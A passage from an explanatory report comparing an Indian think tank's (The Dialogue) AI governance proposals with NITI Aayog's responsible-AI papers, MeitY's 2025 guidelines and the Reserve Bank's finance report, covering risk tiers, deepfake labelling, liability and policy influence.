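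A new statute wouldn't automatically protect people either. The foundation says the 2023 data protection law weakened the public's right to information from government. Still, the foundation's case is stronger for welfare, policing and credit, where people often can't avoid the system or choose another. Voluntary accreditation is easier to defend for low-risk products that customers can stop using.

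### Positions in 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent evidence of The Dialogue's interest in risk tiers is a closed-door roundtable it convened in December 2025 on draft rules for labelling synthetic media, meaning content that AI has created or altered. Participants wanted stricter treatment for risky content and exemptions for routine edits, according to *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules*, a news agency report in The Tribune based on the organisers' press release. The content creator Tuheena Raj feared that captions or a clean-up tool could put an "AI" banner on a video and damage viewers' trust. She thought strong labels should apply mainly to areas such as finance, health, political messaging and deepfakes.

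Advertising representatives worried that unclear rules would push the compliance burden onto small creators and agencies. Akshat Agarwal, a lawyer, argued that the draft confused transparency with preventing harm. These were the participants' views, and the report quotes no one from The Dialogue. It names creators, lawyers, brands and platforms, most of which would bear the cost of labelling, but doesn't mention anyone speaking for victims of deepfakes.

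IT for Change, an Indian digital rights NGO, argued that the same draft did too little. It said labels and user declarations can't adequately address the speed at which synthetic content spreads, and recommended additional duties. It also warned that the IT Rules can't replace a comprehensive framework for AI. At the roundtable, Shivani Singh of the content platform Glance similarly doubted that blanket labelling would solve the deepfake problem. The two proposals are compatible, because the government could exempt captions and colour correction while requiring platforms to act quickly against harmful deepfakes.

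The Dialogue's work on the RAISE Index fits its earlier preference for flexible standards. According to Digital Watch, the opening speaker at the February 2026 panel, from The Dialogue's index partner Aikam, said that AI evolves faster than regulatory cycles and that fixed checklists go out of date. Companies could scan a code and test their own systems, and Rizvi urged the audience to adopt the tool. Self-testing is less demanding than the independent audits The Dialogue proposed in 2023. It can help a company find faults early, but the company can also score itself too generously or keep a poor score private.

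The Dialogue's positions on MeitY's draft governance guidelines and on recent proposals about AI and copyright are unconfirmed. The Internet Freedom Foundation asked the ministry to publish every submission on the draft guidelines. Publishing them would show whether The Dialogue sent one and what it asked for. The Dialogue's clearest confirmed statement on a possible AI law is still the 2023 paper's support for a single regulation in the long term. Such a regulation could be anything from a short statute of principles to a law with the enforceable rights the foundation wants.

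## How do its recommendations compare with NITI Aayog's papers and later government policy?

The Dialogue's recommendations agree with most Indian government policy on AI, partly because NITI Aayog had published many of the same ideas first. The Dialogue added separate duties for deployers and affected people, a distinction between impact and harm, and an accreditation scheme. NITI Aayog's proposals were stronger on risk, government purchasing and a central advisory body. MeitY's 2025 guidelines overlap with both, but whether The Dialogue influenced them is unconfirmed.

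### NITI Aayog's three papers

NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India Part 1* (2021), published in February of that year, sets out seven principles for responsible AI:

- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog derives its principles for responsible AI from the Constitution and the laws made under it. Its paper relies on the Supreme Court's idea of "constitutional morality", which puts the Constitution's values above prevailing social attitudes. It cites cases including Navtej Johar, the 2018 judgment that decriminalised gay sex. The paper covers only "narrow" AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and is mostly about decisions made by algorithms.

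*Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) followed in August 2021 with advice on putting the principles into practice. It recommends stricter regulation as the potential for harm grows. If a system could violate fundamental rights or is very likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices compulsory. Self-regulation may be best for low-risk systems, though it may need support such as a way for people to get redress. If the risk is unclear, regulators could first run a supervised trial, called a sandbox.

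Satish and Syal would leave the existing sector regulators in charge for now, but accept that India may later need new legislation. One of their examples is predictive policing, which uses algorithms that the law on electronic evidence doesn't cover.

A third paper, published in November 2022, applied the principles to facial recognition, using the airport boarding programme DigiYatra as its example. It was still the only official Indian publication on facial recognition when *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Parthasarathy, Ravindran and colleagues, 2024) examined police use of the technology.

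Airport boarding is an easier test of the principles than policing. Verifying a passenger means checking one face against one record, while police may search a whole database for a match. Parthasarathy and colleagues report that Delhi Police used a system originally meant for identifying missing children and treated a score of 80% as a match, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary.

### How the drafts differed

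NITI Aayog consulted on drafts of the first two papers. Its slide deck for an expert meeting in July 2020, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll*, already contained the seven principles and recommended that a research institution manage them.

The second draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was open for comment until 15 January 2021. Its proposed "oversight body" would only have given advice, while existing regulators enforced the rules, so the later change from "oversight" to "advisory" was mostly a change of wording. The draft already proposed calling the body the Council for Ethics and Technology. The final paper kept the Council and added experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity.

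The plans for government purchasing changed more. The draft suggested ethics committees for public AI projects, which would be accountable for whether a system followed the principles. A committee would recommend whether to approve the system, decide how much review it needed, and ensure people had an affordable way to complain. At least one member would represent the people with a stake in the system.

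In the final paper, Satish and Syal suggest an expert committee for some projects, depending on the use. Their list of possible members is open-ended but doesn't mention community representatives. They also warn that more layers of regulation could complicate purchasing. This concern is fair, but the draft gave affected people a clearer say.

### The main differences

| | NITI Aayog, 2021–22 | The Dialogue, 2023 | The Dialogue, 2024 |
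|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Seven | A separate list for each lifecycle stage | Nine, for the whole lifecycle |
| Basis | India's Constitution and laws, compared with international principles | Indian and foreign frameworks, plus its own research | A scan of existing AI regulation |
| Who should act | Government, companies and research institutions | Developers, deployers and the impact population | Developers, deployers and end-users |
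| Risk | Stricter rules for greater potential harm | Approves of risk categories but sets none | Chooses two sensitive sectors but sets no categories |
| Institutions | An advisory council alongside sector regulators | Coordination among existing regulators | Coordination with existing sector rules |
| Enforcement | Compulsory practices for high-risk AI and public purchasing; self-regulation for low-risk AI | Independent audits and accreditation | Audits, ethics committees, compliance with regulations and market mechanisms |
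| Sectors | Mainly public services, with facial recognition as a case study | All | Finance and healthcare |

Most of The Dialogue's nine principles match NITI Aayog's under slightly different names. NITI Aayog separates equality from non-discrimination, while The Dialogue combines them as fairness. Safety, privacy, transparency and accountability are on both lists.

The Dialogue's other four principles are human autonomy, sustainability, governance and contestability. Human autonomy is the clearest addition, since the other three were already in NITI Aayog's work, though not as principles. Satish and Syal mention the environmental effects of training models, devote much of their paper to governance, and want people to know how to lodge a grievance.

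NITI Aayog's seventh principle, on positive human values, has no direct equivalent among the nine. Under that principle, AI should not disturb "social harmony in community relationships", which would be hard to test. It could also discourage honesty. For example, disclosing that a lender's model disadvantages one caste might upset social harmony, but hiding it would be worse.

### Where the principles come from

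The Dialogue builds on NITI Aayog's work. In the 2023 paper, Shekar and colleagues list 18 official frameworks that recommend their principles, starting with NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy. They also cite the facial recognition paper as a source for India's principles. Some of their principles, especially those for deployers and the impact population, came from their own research. It is unconfirmed whether the 2024 report cites NITI Aayog, since Sahiba describes its source only as a scan of current AI regulations.

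NITI Aayog bases its principles on the Constitution, which makes them easier to connect to a legal claim. Its non-discrimination principle lists religion, race, caste, sex, descent, and place of birth or residence, much as the Constitution does for public employment. If a government system treats a citizen unfairly on one of these grounds, the citizen may already have a case in court.

Shekar and colleagues ask developers to look for unfairness to low-income households, gender minorities and children, as well as to caste and religious minorities. The Dialogue's approach is broader in one respect than NITI Aayog's list of grounds, which omits poverty, although NITI Aayog's principle also covers unfair exclusion from services in general.

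### Who has to act

Shekar and colleagues include NITI Aayog's principles among measures that give too little attention to deployers and affected people. This is only partly fair, because the accountability principle covers everyone involved in designing, developing and deploying a system. Satish and Syal also want risk assessments to consider the people involved at every stage, not just the software.

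The lifecycle approach also had a precedent in NITI Aayog's July 2020 draft, whose checklist runs from defining the problem to monitoring a system in use. Its steps for organisations include comparing error rates between groups and assessing potential social impact, which resembles The Dialogue's later distinction between impact and harm.

The Dialogue's main contribution was to specify, in more detail than NITI Aayog's papers, which party causes each problem, at what stage, and what that party should do about it. Its 2023 paper also covers the problems of generative AI, which NITI Aayog's papers, all published before ChatGPT, cover much less.

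NITI Aayog's recommendations address the needs of affected people better. Satish and Syal suggest teaching them about their rights, the role and limits of AI, and how to seek redress. In its 2023 paper, The Dialogue also wants people to understand AI, but mainly so that they use it carefully.

The two approaches could work together. Parthasarathy and colleagues mention a facial recognition project in Telangana that verifies pensioners' identities. Suppose a similar system fails to recognise 2,000 of 100,000 pensioners. Under The Dialogue's framework, the developer should have tested whether the system fails more often for some groups, and the pension office should have staff who can override its rejections. Under NITI Aayog's approach, the risk of denying people a public benefit would justify strict conditions before the state bought the system, and the state could write The Dialogue's duties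 into the contract.

### Risk and enforcement

NITI Aayog's risk-based approach would fill one of the largest gaps in The Dialogue's framework, which has no risk tiers. But NITI Aayog also found it hard to decide which uses are high-risk. In its enforcement draft, it defines them as those that could significantly harm individuals, and asks the public to suggest a framework for identifying them.

NITI Aayog recommended making responsible practices compulsory for any AI system the public sector buys. This is a stronger tool than The Dialogue's voluntary accreditation scheme, because suppliers that want a government contract must meet its terms. Purchasing rules wouldn't cover private banks, however, so they would have to work alongside financial regulation.

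Both organisations want the state to explain its decisions. Satish and Syal point out that Indian judges and administrative authorities must give reasons for their decisions, so automated versions of those decisions would probably have to be explainable. Shekar and colleagues go further and recommend models that are explainable by design for the most serious government uses.

NITI Aayog also had a clearer plan for coordination. Its Council would have helped regulators avoid inconsistent policies and encouraged states to adopt similar rules, so that nobody could exploit gaps in one state's rules. The Dialogue's 2023 paper, written two years later, calls for coordination without naming a body to lead it. Inconsistency between states is now also a concern for the RAISE Index, which The Dialogue developed with Telangana's AI body. If other states adopt different tests, companies could face several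 scores for the same system.

### The 2025 guidelines

MeitY released its guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to The Tribune's *MeitY unveils India AI governance guidelines* (2025). The seven principles, which the guidelines call sutras, are:

- trust as the foundation
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that are understandable by design
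- safety, resilience and sustainability

The guidelines depart from the earlier papers mainly in the principle of "Innovation over restraint", which means that, other things being equal, India should prefer responsible innovation to caution. NITI Aayog wrote of balancing innovation against risk, and The Dialogue wrote in its 2023 paper that countries shouldn't sacrifice safety for growth. Both supported innovation, but neither made preferring it a principle. Both also included privacy in their lists of principles, while the guidelines don't list it separately.

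The guidelines rely on existing laws and sector regulators, with targeted changes where there are gaps. Satish and Syal had recommended much the same approach, as had The Dialogue.

The guidelines match The Dialogue's recommendations most closely on liability. They recommend grading liability according to an organisation's function, the level of risk and whether the organisation took proper care. Shekar and colleagues also wanted liability to vary between parties, but neither text gives a formula for dividing damages. The guidelines are closer to NITI Aayog on risk, since they call for an Indian risk assessment framework and allow extra obligations for sensitive uses. They otherwise favour voluntary measures.

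MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) give central institutions a clearer role than The Dialogue did. An AI Governance Group would coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, advised by a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. An AI Safety Institute would do research and testing. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2025), an American research institute, an earlier draft proposed a coordination committee of ministries, a technical secretariat and a database of AI incidents.

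The Governance Group would do some of the work NITI Aayog had planned for its Council, but it is made up of officials, whereas the Council would have been independent, with seats for civil society. The Group may find it easier to get ministries to cooperate, but it is less likely to criticise the government's own use of AI.

### The Reserve Bank's report on finance

For finance, the best comparison is the August 2025 report from which MeitY took its seven principles. The Reserve Bank of India published the report, and a committee chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay wrote it. *RBI framework responsible and ethical enablement of artificial intelligence in financial sector*, a commentary by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan, notes that the report also covers banks that outsource their AI.

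The Reserve Bank committee's proposals include risk-based audits, incident reporting, AI policies approved by company boards and a sandbox for testing, according to NeGD, the government's e-governance division. The Dialogue's 2024 report had already recommended audits and ethics committees for finance. The committee gave more attention to what a regulator needs. A regulator could learn from incident reports, for example, that several banks have had trouble with the same supplier's model, which a single bank's ethics committee might never discover.

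The committee's report isn't binding, but the Reserve Bank could turn its proposals into binding rules for the firms it supervises, a power The Dialogue doesn't have.

### Does the government now want an AI law?

The government's position has changed more than once. The Dialogue's 2023 paper cites an April 2023 article headlined "India backs off on AI regulation" and a June report in which a minister promised AI rules to keep citizens safe. When Shekar and colleagues called a single AI regulation the long-term ideal, they added "as envisioned by the government". They were endorsing an official plan, so a future law wouldn't by itself show that ministers had taken their advice.

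As of November 2025, the government had no plans for such a law, according to Chambers and Partners. It is now considering regulation again, but its promised consultation paper is overdue and it hasn't committed to a particular law. It is too early to compare its plans with The Dialogue's recommendations.

### Did The Dialogue influence policy?

The Dialogue's two main texts can't have influenced NITI Aayog's papers, which came out earlier. NITI Aayog also didn't name The Dialogue in its acknowledgements in February and August 2021. It did thank the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, another Indian think tank, and two Vidhi staff members reviewed the enforcement draft. This is direct evidence that Vidhi contributed, but not that it changed any particular recommendation.

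The Dialogue may have influenced the 2025 guidelines, but this is unconfirmed. AI Data & Analytics Network reports in *India unveils new AI governance guidelines to encourage responsible adoption* that the public consultation received more than 2,500 submissions, and that a second committee then reviewed the comments and refined the text. Because there were so many contributors, and similar principles were already common in India and abroad, a resemblance to The Dialogue's work is weak evidence of influence. Showing a direct connection would require a citation in the guidelines, a seat on a drafting committee or an official acknowledgement, and none of these is confirmed.

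The guidelines have a clearer link to NITI Aayog's work. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, whom NITI Aayog thanked in both 2021 papers, chaired the committee that finalised the guidelines.

The most suggestive parallel is with the views of MeitY's S. Krishnan, who sent a message to the launch of The Dialogue's coalition. In Rediff's *Multi-Stakeholder AI Approach*, he gives developers, deployers and users each a share of the responsibility for safe and trustworthy AI. This is close to The Dialogue's division, but NIST and the EU had already assigned different roles to different parties. Krishnan's "users" may also be a narrower group than the impact population.

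The Dialogue has had access to official events. Shekar and colleagues recommended promoting their framework through the Global Partnership on AI, and Rizvi moderated a session at the partnership's New Delhi summit in December 2023, according to India Education Diary. But the session, whose speakers included the head of the payments company Paytm, was about how industries could adopt AI, so it isn't evidence that governments discussed The Dialogue's framework there.
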